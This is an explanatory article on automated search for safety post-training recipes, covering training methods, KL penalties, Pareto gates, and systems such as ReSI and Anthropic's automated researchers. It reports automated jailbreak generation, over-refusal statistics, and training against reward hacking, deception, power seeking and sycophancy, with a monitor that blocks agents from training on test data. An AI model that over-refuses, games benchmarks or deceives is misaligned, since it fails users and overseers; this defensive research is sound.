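# Automated search for safety post-training recipes

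## What is a safety post-training recipe?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline the ones it should. Post-training is all the later training used to shape the model's behavior. Safety post-training is the part meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, avoid doing harm in other ways, and report honestly, while staying useful for everything else.

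A recipe is a complete set of post-training choices, including which examples the model learns from and which saved copy of the model (the checkpoint) the developer keeps. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety recipe as four items: the successful attacks to learn from, the training method, the proportions of the data mixture, and settings such as the learning rate. A full recipe also includes reward weights, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the choice of checkpoint. People have mostly made these choices by experience and trial runs. AI agents and optimisation algorithms can now also make them through recipe search, which means repeatedly proposing a recipe, training a model with it and scoring the result.

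### Three ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. The developer collects prompts paired with these responses, and training raises the probability that the model produces each word of them. The training loss covers only the responses, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) specifies for its own runs, so the model does not learn to write the prompts. If the data pair harmful requests with refusals, the model learns to refuse such requests. However, SFT has no way to mark a response as bad.

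Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the likelihood of the better response relative to the other. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models, shows that this comparison can help even when imitating the better responses alone does harm. When the team trained their 7-billion-parameter model to imitate responses from a strong model, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same responses with worse ones from a much weaker model and ran DPO, the score rose to 72.9.

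In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a maths answer, a reward model (a model trained, usually on human comparisons, to score responses) or a judge model (a language model instructed to grade another model's output). The popular algorithm GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The design of the score matters a great deal for safety. AlphaAlign, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues let their system choose from, gives a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful request. A response to a similar-looking harmless request earns 0 unless it is safe and complies in full.

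*WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and RL as the usual ingredients of a modern pipeline, and Olmo 3 uses them in that order.

### Refusal, harmlessness and honesty

Refusal training is the narrowest of the safety aims. It first needs a policy that defines which requests count as harmful and what a good refusal looks like. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, uses three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal, for someone asking about methods of self-harm, acknowledges the person's emotional state but still declines. The third type, compliance, covers borderline requests, such as classifying a hateful text rather than writing one.

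Harmlessness requires more than refusing harmful requests, most obviously when models act through tools. For example, a user with a full disk may ask an agent to delete as many files as possible. The agent has no reason to refuse, but it does harm if it deletes important documents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on tasks like this. All of them scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. Their developers' safety training may not have covered such cases.

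Honesty training tries to reduce deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) treats both as post-training targets, along with compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) counts honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness among the behaviours that preference tuning can promote.

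### Reward, and a price for moving

RL has an obvious danger. A reward model is only a rough stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its scores without restraint will find responses that score well and are bad. So developers often charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference, x for a prompt, y for a response and r for the reward. The standard objective, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out, is to make the following quantity J as large as possible:

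$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The objective is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a penalty on that movement that keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful.

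The objective has an exact solution. Take each response's probability under the reference model, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 20% of the time and a harmless lookalike 2% of the time. The reward model correctly scores refusing the harmful request 1 point above answering it. On the lookalike it makes a small mistake and puts refusal 0.2 points ahead. The fully trained model then behaves like this:

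| β | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 53% |

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, so it learns little, while a small β lets it follow the reward model even where the reward model is wrong. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 barely helps on the harmful request and quadruples refusals of the harmless one.

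Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the objective, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns can make a model forget what it knew. Recent recipes have moved in that direction anyway. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a β of 0.1 in the RL stage of its 32-billion-parameter model. Its successor, Olmo 3, dropped the penalty, and the team saw no over-optimisation or instability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several other projects that did better without the penalty. But a program could check the answers to 70 to 80% of Olmo 3's RL prompts, so training had fewer reward mistakes to magnify than it usually would with safety rewards.

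DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The exact solution, turned around, expresses the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss over pairs. Write s for a response's implied reward without the prompt term, s_w for the better response of a pair and s_l for the worse, and let σ be the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the average over all pairs of

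$$\ell=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l),\qquad s=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

In DPO too, a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training, which is why DPO overfits more easily than RL with an explicit KL penalty.

### The choices in a recipe

The training recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model is an example of a full set of choices. Its developers trained the model for everyday chat, so safety was only one of their aims.

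| Choice | What Olmo 3 Instruct 7B used |
|---|---|
| Data sources and proportions | 2.15 million SFT prompts, about 5% of them for safety; 260,000 preference pairs, about 10% for safety |
| Objective | SFT, then DPO, then RL |
| Reward | A different scorer for each domain: answer checkers for maths, test cases for code, a judge model for chat |
| KL strength | β of 5 in DPO; no penalty in RL |
| Learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT; 10⁻⁶ in DPO and RL |
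| Training length | Two passes over the SFT data, one over the pairs, 450 RL steps |
| Checkpoint | Best average score, then response length and a hands-on trial |

Values like β can be interpreted only within their own recipe. Olmo 3's β of 5 isn't comparable to Plaut's default of 0.1, because Olmo 3's version of the loss divides by the length of the response.

When a reward combines several scores, reward weights set how much each one counts. Mu and colleagues take the reward model's score and add a weighted sum of features, such as the probability that a response is judgemental. They fit the weights automatically.

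The choices also interact in unplanned ways. The larger Olmo 3 Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, went through 750 steps of RL on prompts with no safety category. When the team extended the run to 2,300 steps, the model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak, a test of disguised harmful requests, rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

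### Two opposite errors

A safety-trained model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that draw a harmful response. Each checkpoint produces thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so a judge model or a smaller classifier labels the harmful ones. Mu and colleagues tested their graders on 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand. The smallest model matched the human labels 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

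Over-refusal is refusing or hedging on a harmless request, and tests for it use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 such prompts, which share the vocabulary or form of unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists several similar test sets. Models seem to over-refuse because they learn surface cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models are more likely to reject a harmless request the closer its meaning is to the phrases that set off refusals.

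*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues for measuring how often a model answers harmful prompts together with how often it refuses harmless ones. The Olmo 3 report's results for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter comparison model, show why. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still has the highest safety average in its table, 88.5, because that average covers six tests and a model that refused everything would do very well on four of them.

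### From raw data to a checkpoint

Suppose a developer has a chat model that is vulnerable to role-play attacks. She runs 10,000 adversarial prompts against it, and a judge model marks 4,000 of the responses as harmful, an attack success rate of 40%. She takes 2,000 of the successful prompts for training, and a stronger model writes a good refusal for each. She sets aside the rest of the attacks for testing.

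If she stopped there, she would probably teach the model to refuse anything that resembles role-play, so she adds 2,000 harmless role-play requests with full answers. Decent evidence supports this step. When *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse political persuasion, the model refused 3 to 8% of legitimate requests near the boundary if the data included such paired prompts, and up to 49% if it didn't. She then mixes in 4,000 examples from earlier safety training, so that the model keeps its old defences, and 32,000 general ones. Finally, she runs SFT twice over all 40,000 examples.

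Next she runs DPO. The model writes several responses to each of 10,000 fresh prompts, the judge picks the best and the worst, and she trains on the pairs for 100 steps with β at 0.1, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. On the held-back tests, the attack success rate at the four checkpoints is 27%, 19%, 14% and 12%, and the over-refusal rate is 4%, 6%, 9% and 17%. The last 25 steps lower attack success by two points but raise over-refusal by eight. She had decided beforehand to accept no more than 10% over-refusal, so she keeps the third checkpoint.

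### Reading a Pareto frontier

Call that result recipe A, and suppose she tries three others.

| Recipe | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 9% | 71 |
| B | 6% | 31% | 70 |
| C | 28% | 3% | 72 |
| D | 20% | 12% | 74 |

A beats D on both safety columns, so D is eliminated if those are the only measures. Between any two of A, B and C, the recipe that does better on one error does worse on the other. These three form the Pareto frontier, which is the set of recipes that no other tested recipe matches on every measure and beats on at least one. Adding the maths column puts D back on the frontier, because it has the best maths score. The more measures a developer tracks, the fewer recipes are eliminated. The frontier alone doesn't determine which recipe is best, so someone still has to decide how much over-refusal is tolerable. Zheng and colleagues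 use a gate that passes only recipes that limit over-refusal and preserve instruction following, then choose the one with the largest safety gain.

A search aims to push the frontier between safety and helpfulness outwards, which may be hard, though moving along it is easy. Plaut trained four models with DPO: for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, and for both at once. The results fell close to a single downward line (R² = 0.77), and none clearly improved on both. The training data did contain behaviour that scored well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models didn't learn it. These results cover one method on one set of 144 tasks, so a better recipe may well exist.

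### From capability to safety

Developers already have a working procedure for capabilities such as maths and coding. They sweep, which means they train many versions of a model with different settings and keep whichever scores best on benchmarks. The Olmo 3 team swept learning rates and dataset sizes and compared nine hand-made data mixtures with a near-uniform one. Intuition was a poor guide, as adding more coding prompts to the preference data lowered one coding score from 68.5 to 51.7. Settings also don't carry over well between models. For example, OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in an existing recipe for Llama 3.1.

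Automatic search is a small step from sweeping by hand. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose recipes and a statistical optimiser to choose which to train, then keeps the checkpoint with the highest average score. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 41.1 on six benchmarks of maths, coding, science and health, compared with 15.4 for the best competing method.

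A maths score closely matches the goal, because a program can check the answer and a model cannot raise its score by declining to give one. Safety scores, however, depend on a judge's opinion, a model can improve many of them by refusing more, and the attackers who matter will try things that no benchmark contains. Does training many models and keeping the best still work when the target is safety?

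## How does an automated recipe search work?

A recipe search repeats one cycle of work, whether the target is maths or safety:

1. Measure the starting model on every test.
2. Propose a recipe.
3. Train a fresh copy of the starting model with it.
4. Score the new model for safety and usefulness.
5. Apply the gates, which exclude a recipe whatever its safety score, for example because the new model refuses too many harmless requests.
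6. Record the recipe and its scores, including those of failures.
7. Return to step 2, unless the budget has run out or recent trials have brought no improvement.
8. Keep the best recipe that passed every gate.

Each trial starts from the same copy of the model so differences in score come from the recipe, not from earlier training. The search also records failures because they show which recipes to avoid.

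Steps 3 and 4 take almost all of the time. Writing a new recipe takes seconds, but training and testing a model usually takes hours, so a search can run only a few trials. Liu and colleagues' runs on several domains at once had between 8 and 17 trials each. Most of the design effort therefore goes into step 2, choosing what to try next.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of settings, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026) searched over the base model and eight settings for SFT and RL, with two to six options for each, which makes 34,992 recipes. A recipe picked at random took about 4.5 GPU-hours to train and test, so the full grid would take one GPU about 18 years.

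Random search picks recipes at random from the search space, and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat. The probability that at least one of n draws is among the best 5% of recipes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 51% for 14 draws and 95% for 59, no matter how many settings the recipe has.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the record of past trials. It fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, which predicts the score of an untested recipe and how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function then picks the next trial. One common choice is to maximise

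$$\text{predicted score}+\kappa\times\text{uncertainty}$$

where κ sets how much the search values exploration. Suppose the surrogate predicts 70 ± 1 for one recipe and 68 ± 4 for another. With κ at 1 the totals are 71 and 72, so the search tries the second recipe, which looks worse on average but might turn out much better.

Chwa and colleagues compared several methods on ten medical datasets. These included two standard Bayesian optimisers (TPE and SMAC), a Bayesian optimiser with early stopping (BOHB), and the team's own system, AutoPipe.

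| Method | Average benchmark score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One random recipe | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Random search | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| TPE | 58.8 | 65.2 |
| SMAC | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| BOHB | 59.3 | 98.5 |
| TPE, trials stopped early | 53.9 | 6.0 |
| AutoPipe | 59.4 | 9.5 |

Picking the best of several random recipes instead of using just one gained 21 points. Replacing random search with a Bayesian optimiser gained at most two more.

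### Stopping weak runs early

Early stopping saves compute by ending unpromising trials before they finish. The basic version is successive halving, for which *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) gives pseudocode. For example, a search might train 27 recipes for 10 steps each and keep the best nine. It then trains those nine for 30 steps each and keeps three, trains the three for 90 steps each and keeps one, and trains that one for 270 steps. Each round takes 270 steps in total, so the search takes 1,080, compared with 7,290 for training all 27 recipes for 270 steps each.

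Choosing how many recipes to start with is difficult. If there are too many, each gets so little training that the search drops good ones by accident. If there are too few, the search may use its training budget on mediocre ones. *Hyperband* (2016) calls this the "n versus B/n" problem, where n is the number of recipes and B is the total budget, and addresses it by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers.

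Both methods assume that a recipe that looks good early will look good at the end. This is doubtful when SFT comes before RL, because a model that does better after SFT may not do better after RL. In Chwa and colleagues' comparison, stopping TPE's trials early cut its cost by over 90% but lost about five points.

AutoPipe avoids most of that loss by training a ranking model on past runs with other datasets to predict which recipes will suit the new one. It then corrects these predictions with short trials that stop halfway through SFT. Without the past runs, it did about as well as the other early-stopped methods. The 9.5 GPU-hours exclude the compute used for those runs, so AutoPipe saves compute mainly for developers who already have a large log of experiments.

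### A language model that reads the log

A language model can also read the record of past trials and propose the next one. An early example is LaMDAgent (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025), built at NEC. Its agent, GPT-4o, chooses from a list of actions, such as running SFT on a certain dataset or merging two models. The system carries out the action and tests the result, and the agent then rewrites a text memory of what has worked and what to try next.

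After 100 such iterations, LaMDAgent had raised a small chat model's accuracy at using tools from 41% to 50% without hurting its chat score. Training on all the tool data at once had made the model worse at both. The best recipe used only some of the datasets, in a particular order. In a separate experiment on maths, common sense and reading, the agent's choices led to an average score of 52.7, compared with 50.8 for random choices from the same list. The agent tended to repeat itself, so Yano and colleagues had to instruct it to explore.

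*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods to test whether language models do better than ordinary optimisers. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time to tune the pretraining of the same tiny language model. This task is far from safety training, but the comparison is unusually well controlled. Every method started from a score of about 0.991, and lower scores are better.

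| Method | Best score |
|---|---|
| Language model choosing values for 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Language model editing the training code | 0.9814 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of an optimiser and a language model | 0.9763 |

The language model in these runs was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. When it chose values for the settings directly, it stayed close to its starting values and barely improved on them. Two other methods built on the same model explored widely, but 48% and 61% of their trials crashed because they ran out of memory. Random search crashed in 56% of trials and TPE in 11%, so the language model seems to have learned little from the crashes in its log.

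The hybrid did better than either of its parts, an optimiser called CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES tracked where good settings lay and passed that information to the language model, which made 30% of the proposals. When Ferreira and colleagues raised that share to 80%, the score worsened to 0.9902. With a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of the best at the time, code editing improved to 0.9770, level with TPE, and the hybrid improved to 0.9739. Better models may have changed this ranking since then.

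The main argument for using a language model is that it can propose changes that aren't numerical. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) gives the example of replacing one network design with another, which a standard optimiser can do only if somebody has already listed the alternative. There is weaker evidence that language models help choose among options already listed. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a surrogate with language models that summarise the log, propose edits and rank them. With 15 trials the system scored 42.2, against 40.0 for random recipes. Removing the ranking step lowered the best score from 42.3 to 41.8, but three repeats of the complete search ranged from 41.7 to 42.3, so the step's effect may be noise.

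### ReSI: the recipe and the pilots

ReSI, a system by Zheng and colleagues, applies the loop to safety. It works in rounds, each meant to repair the current model's weaknesses. At the start of a round, three automated attack methods (DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC) rewrite harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training set. A judge model then grades the current model's responses from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps only the attacks that score 5, which means the model fully complied.

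ReSI writes the four parts of a recipe as a tuple:

$$\rho=(\alpha,\;m,\;\lambda,\;h)$$

- α is the attack data: the fraction of each attack method's successes to train on.
- m is the training method. ReSI has three: SFT on harmful requests paired with harmless lookalikes, SFT on critiques of the model's own responses, and RL with the AlphaAlign reward.
- λ is the mixture, made up of three fractions that sum to one: new safety data, replayed data from earlier safety training, and general tasks.
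- h is the hyperparameters, the remaining settings.

The pilot stage narrows down α and m cheaply. ReSI pairs every attack source with every training method, which gives nine pilots, and trains each on 512 successful attacks. The mixture is all new safety data, the hyperparameters are defaults, and training stops after 128 updates for SFT or 8 iterations for RL. The safety gain is the fall in attack success rate on 128 held-back requests:

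$$g(\rho)=\mathrm{ASR}(M_t)-\mathrm{ASR}(M_\rho)$$

where M_t is the current model and M_ρ the newly trained one. If WildJailbreak attacks already succeed less than 5% of the time, there is little left to measure, so ReSI uses 50 prompts from H-CoT instead. H-CoT is a harder attack that hijacks a model's reasoning. One pilot with a small gain may get a second chance with 2,048 attacks, in case it only needed more data. The two best combinations of source and method go on the shortlist.

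### Full-scale training and the gate

ReSI then trains the two shortlisted recipes on every successful attack from their sources, for up to 512 SFT updates or 62 RL iterations. Each resulting model faces what Zheng and colleagues call the Pareto gate. A recipe passes only if all three of these conditions hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g(\rho)&>0\\
\mathrm{BC}(M_\rho)&\ge \mathrm{BC}(M_0)-\epsilon\\
\mathrm{IF}(M_\rho)&\ge \mathrm{IF}(M_0)-\epsilon
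\end{aligned}
$$

BC is benign compliance, the share of 50 harmless XSTest requests that the model answers in full. IF is instruction-following accuracy on 50 prompts from the IFEval benchmark. The tolerance ε is three percentage points. Each XSTest request is worth two points, so a model can fully answer one fewer request and still pass, but not two fewer.

The safety condition compares the new model with the current one, M_t, while the other two conditions compare it with the original model, M_0. If the gate also compared usefulness with M_t, three rounds could each lose three points and still pass, for a total loss of nine points.

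A recipe that falls short gets a repair, according to four rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What ReSI changes |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The safety gain is small | Adds successful attacks from another source |
| S2 | Benign compliance falls too far | Adds a harmless counterpart for each harmful prompt, and samples harmless prompts two or three times as heavily |
| S3 | Instruction following falls too far | Makes 15–20% of the data general tasks, or halves the learning rate or the number of updates |
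| S4 | An SFT recipe passes the gate | Continues training from that checkpoint with RL |

S4 can also rescue a failed recipe, but only if its SFT checkpoint cut attack success by at least five points and lost no more than six points on either usefulness measure. Before RL begins, the model answers each prompt eight times. ReSI discards any prompt whose eight responses all earn the same reward, because GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

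Each shortlisted recipe gets at most three repairs in its SFT phase and three more in its RL phase. Including the nine pilots and the second chance, each round takes at most 26 training runs. The winner becomes the target of the next round. ReSI stops when no candidate passes, or after three rounds by default.

### One search from start to finish

In one round on Qwen3.6-27B described by Zheng and colleagues, three pilots trained the model on critiques, each using attacks from a different source. H-CoT's success rate fell to 16% with JailbreakSkill's attacks and to 30% with the other two sources, so JailbreakSkill went forward.

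The full-scale run used four times as much data and did worse. H-CoT attacks succeeded 26% of the time, and instruction following was at 92%, six points below the original model. The run failed the gate but met the conditions for a rescue, so ReSI continued training from it with RL. After 20 iterations, H-CoT success had fallen to 4% and instruction following had risen to 96%, and this checkpoint passed the gate. After 50 iterations, H-CoT success had risen to 8%, so ReSI kept the earlier checkpoint.

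The source chosen in the pilot eventually worked, but the pilot predicted the results of the full-scale run poorly. The full-scale run also changed the balance of the data and the number of updates, so it's unclear which change made the results worse.

The language model, GPT-4o, plays a small part in the search. It writes the reasons for each proposal and chooses among repairs that the software can carry out. The surrounding framework runs the training and testing, enforces the budgets, applies the gate and selects the winner. Because the pilots already cover every pairing of source and method, ReSI is closer to a small grid search with a list of repairs than to an autonomous researcher. Trying the repairs in a fixed order might work nearly as well as having GPT-4o choose them. GPT-4o probably has more influence as the judge, since its grades determine which responses count as unsafe.

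### Structured Recipe Optimization

Liu and colleagues gave the language model much more to do in their capability system, Structured Recipe Optimization, which starts with only a base model and a list of benchmarks. An agent searches the internet for datasets, inspects examples and writes prompts for generating more data. It also lists options for mixing the sources. The software checks that each option works, and the valid combinations become the search space.

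The Bayesian optimiser that chooses among the language model's proposals uses one random forest per domain as its surrogate. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the more the trees disagree, the less certain the prediction is. Until five trials are complete, there is too little data to fit the forests, so the system relies on the language model's estimates.

The optimiser uses expected hypervolume improvement to pick each trial. With two objectives, hypervolume is an area. For example, a search might score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 10 and have two recipes on its Pareto frontier, A at (3, 8) and B at (7, 4). The rectangles from (0, 0) to A and from (0, 0) to B together cover an area of 40, and a new recipe is an improvement if it enlarges that area.

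Now consider two candidates:

- C will almost certainly score (5, 6). That would raise the area to 44, an improvement of 4.
- D is a gamble. It has a 50% chance of (7, 7), which would raise the area to 52, and a 50% chance of (3, 3), which would add nothing. The expected improvement is half of 12, or 6.

The optimiser picks D, even though D's average outcome, (5, 5), is worse than C's. A failed trial uses up only one training run, while a success improves the frontier permanently. A plain average is also a poor guide to the frontier. A, B and C all average 5.5, so by that measure C would add nothing, though it offers a balance that neither A nor B has.

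With more objectives the area becomes a volume. Liu and colleagues estimate the expected improvement by drawing 64 possible outcomes y for each candidate from the forests and averaging:

$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\big[\mathrm{HV}(P\cup\{y_i\})-\mathrm{HV}(P)\big]$$

where P is the current frontier and HV its hypervolume. The corner from which the rectangles start matters too. Liu and colleagues put it at the base model's scores. A safety search could put it at the lowest acceptable helpfulness, and then a model that refused nearly everything would add no area at all.

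With GPT-5.4 as the agent, Structured Recipe Optimization led 41.1 to 15.4 on Qwen3-1.7B, mostly because its competitors did badly with that agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead, it scored 45.3 and the strongest competitor 45.1, practically a tie. On the larger Qwen3-4B, it led by 9 points with one agent and 13 with the other, so the advantage seems real but usually much smaller than the 26 points in the first comparison.

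Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the optimiser's choice with the language model's confidence lowered performance by 4.2 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. Drawing candidates at random instead of asking the language model for them lowered it by 1.3 and 3.6 points. Dropping the explicit search space and letting the agent design each recipe freely caused by far the largest drops, 10.8 and 13.5 points.

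### Fixed and open-ended search spaces

A fixed search space makes trials comparable. If every recipe is chosen from the same lists of options, the search can fit a surrogate model to all past trials and combine a good data source from one recipe with a good learning rate from another. Past trials are much harder to reuse when an agent writes new code for each one. A fixed space also makes cheating easier to prevent, because an agent that can only choose from the lists can't rewrite the tests or train on their answers.

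A search over a fixed space can't find a recipe that nobody listed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Liu and colleagues tried a small fixed space with one dataset and eight combinations of SFT settings, followed by RL. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 55.7, compared with 68.2 when an agent built the space. More open-ended search seems able to reach higher scores but also to fall much lower. AutoTrainess, a more open-ended agent, did best of all with 79.1, but switching its language model from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.4 lowered its score to 61.4. The same switch changed the score of Structured Recipe Optimization by about one point.

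Which searcher to use also depends on the kind of search space. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, optimisers beat the language model when both had to choose from 14 settings, but the language model did much better once it could edit the code. Editing needs a capable model, though. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced code that failed in about nine out of ten trials.

ReSI searches for safety recipes within a fixed space of three attack sources, three training methods and four repairs. Its searches on all four models ended because no new candidate passed the gate. This means ReSI had run out of useful recipes in that space, but a better one may exist outside it. People can add new attacks and methods, but ReSI does not invent any itself. Anthropic's automated researchers have a more open-ended search because they develop their own training methods.

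## What have searches run by AI agents achieved?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's automated researchers work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, the agents looked for a recipe that would reduce the failure in a small open model without badly damaging the model's other abilities. They found one every time, but the measured safety improvement depends heavily on the test.

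### How the automated researchers work

Before a search begins, four agents read the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods. Five researchers, each an instance of Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. In each iteration, a researcher does the following:

1. It reads the survey, a leaderboard of all methods so far, and a forum where the five researchers post their findings.
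2. It writes a short paper describing a new method. It can't edit this paper once results come in.
3. It submits its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that train on benchmark data or on responses from a stronger model.
4. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate evaluator and posts the scores.

Without the ban on stronger models, the agents could have had Claude write good responses and trained the small model to imitate them. That might well have worked, but it wouldn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

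The agents know which benchmarks count and how the untrained model scores on them, but they never see the test questions. They know nothing about the held-out test except that it exists. Its data are stored in a separate user account that they don't have permission to read.

### The score

Each failure has three to five scored benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the evaluator calculates the headroom closed, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 that the recipe removes:

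$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its headroom. The total score is the geometric mean over the n benchmarks, which means multiplying the shares together and taking the nth root:

$$\text{total}=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n}c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

Because the shares are multiplied, a single zero makes the total zero. Suppose a recipe closes 75% of the headroom on one benchmark and 80% on another. The total then depends on the third:

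| Closed on the third benchmark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 39% |
| 50% | 68% | 67% |

Chen and colleagues scored recipes by the geometric mean of their benchmark results, so an agent could usually gain most by improving on the hardest benchmark. With an ordinary average, it could ignore that benchmark and still score 52%. They chose the geometric mean to reward recipes that change the behaviour itself, not just the answers to one test. They found that searches with only one scored benchmark produced recipes that mostly failed on the others.

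Recipes must then pass a check of general ability on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), GSM8K and IFEval. A recipe fails if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so the intervals are wide and a model can lose around 11 points and still pass.

### Results on ten failures

The table shows the best total for each failure, along with the hidden test and the larger model on which Chen and colleagues tried the chosen recipe.

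| Failure | Target model | Headroom closed | What the held-out test used | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical acts | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | 82% | New incentives to deceive | Gemma 2 9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% | An agent that uses tools | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks | Olmo 3 7B |
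| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60% | Stories about two people | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 57% | Cases under European privacy law | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | Other games from a scored benchmark | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | Checking summaries against a source | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39% | Science questions | Phi-4 14B |
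| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% | Repeated pushback in conversation | Qwen3.5 4B |

On all ten failures, the leaderboard's top recipe also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen recipes to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, some from a different developer. For example, the deception recipe worked on a version of Gemma 4.5 times as large. The recipe for concealing uncertainty closed less than half as much headroom as the deception recipe, but its gain carried over to science questions and to Phi-4.

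The held-out tests vary in difficulty. The prompt injection test moves the attack into a different kind of task, where an agent reads the malicious instruction in a tool's output. The power-seeking test uses unseen games from the same collection as the scored games, so passing it is weaker evidence that the behaviour has changed in general.

The percentages also somewhat overstate how well the searches worked. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the target model with the most room to improve, and each total is the highest of many noisy scores, often about 150 of them. The percentages aren't comparable between failures, because the models and benchmarks differ. A low total may also include a large gain on one benchmark. The sycophancy winner closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its total of 26% implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

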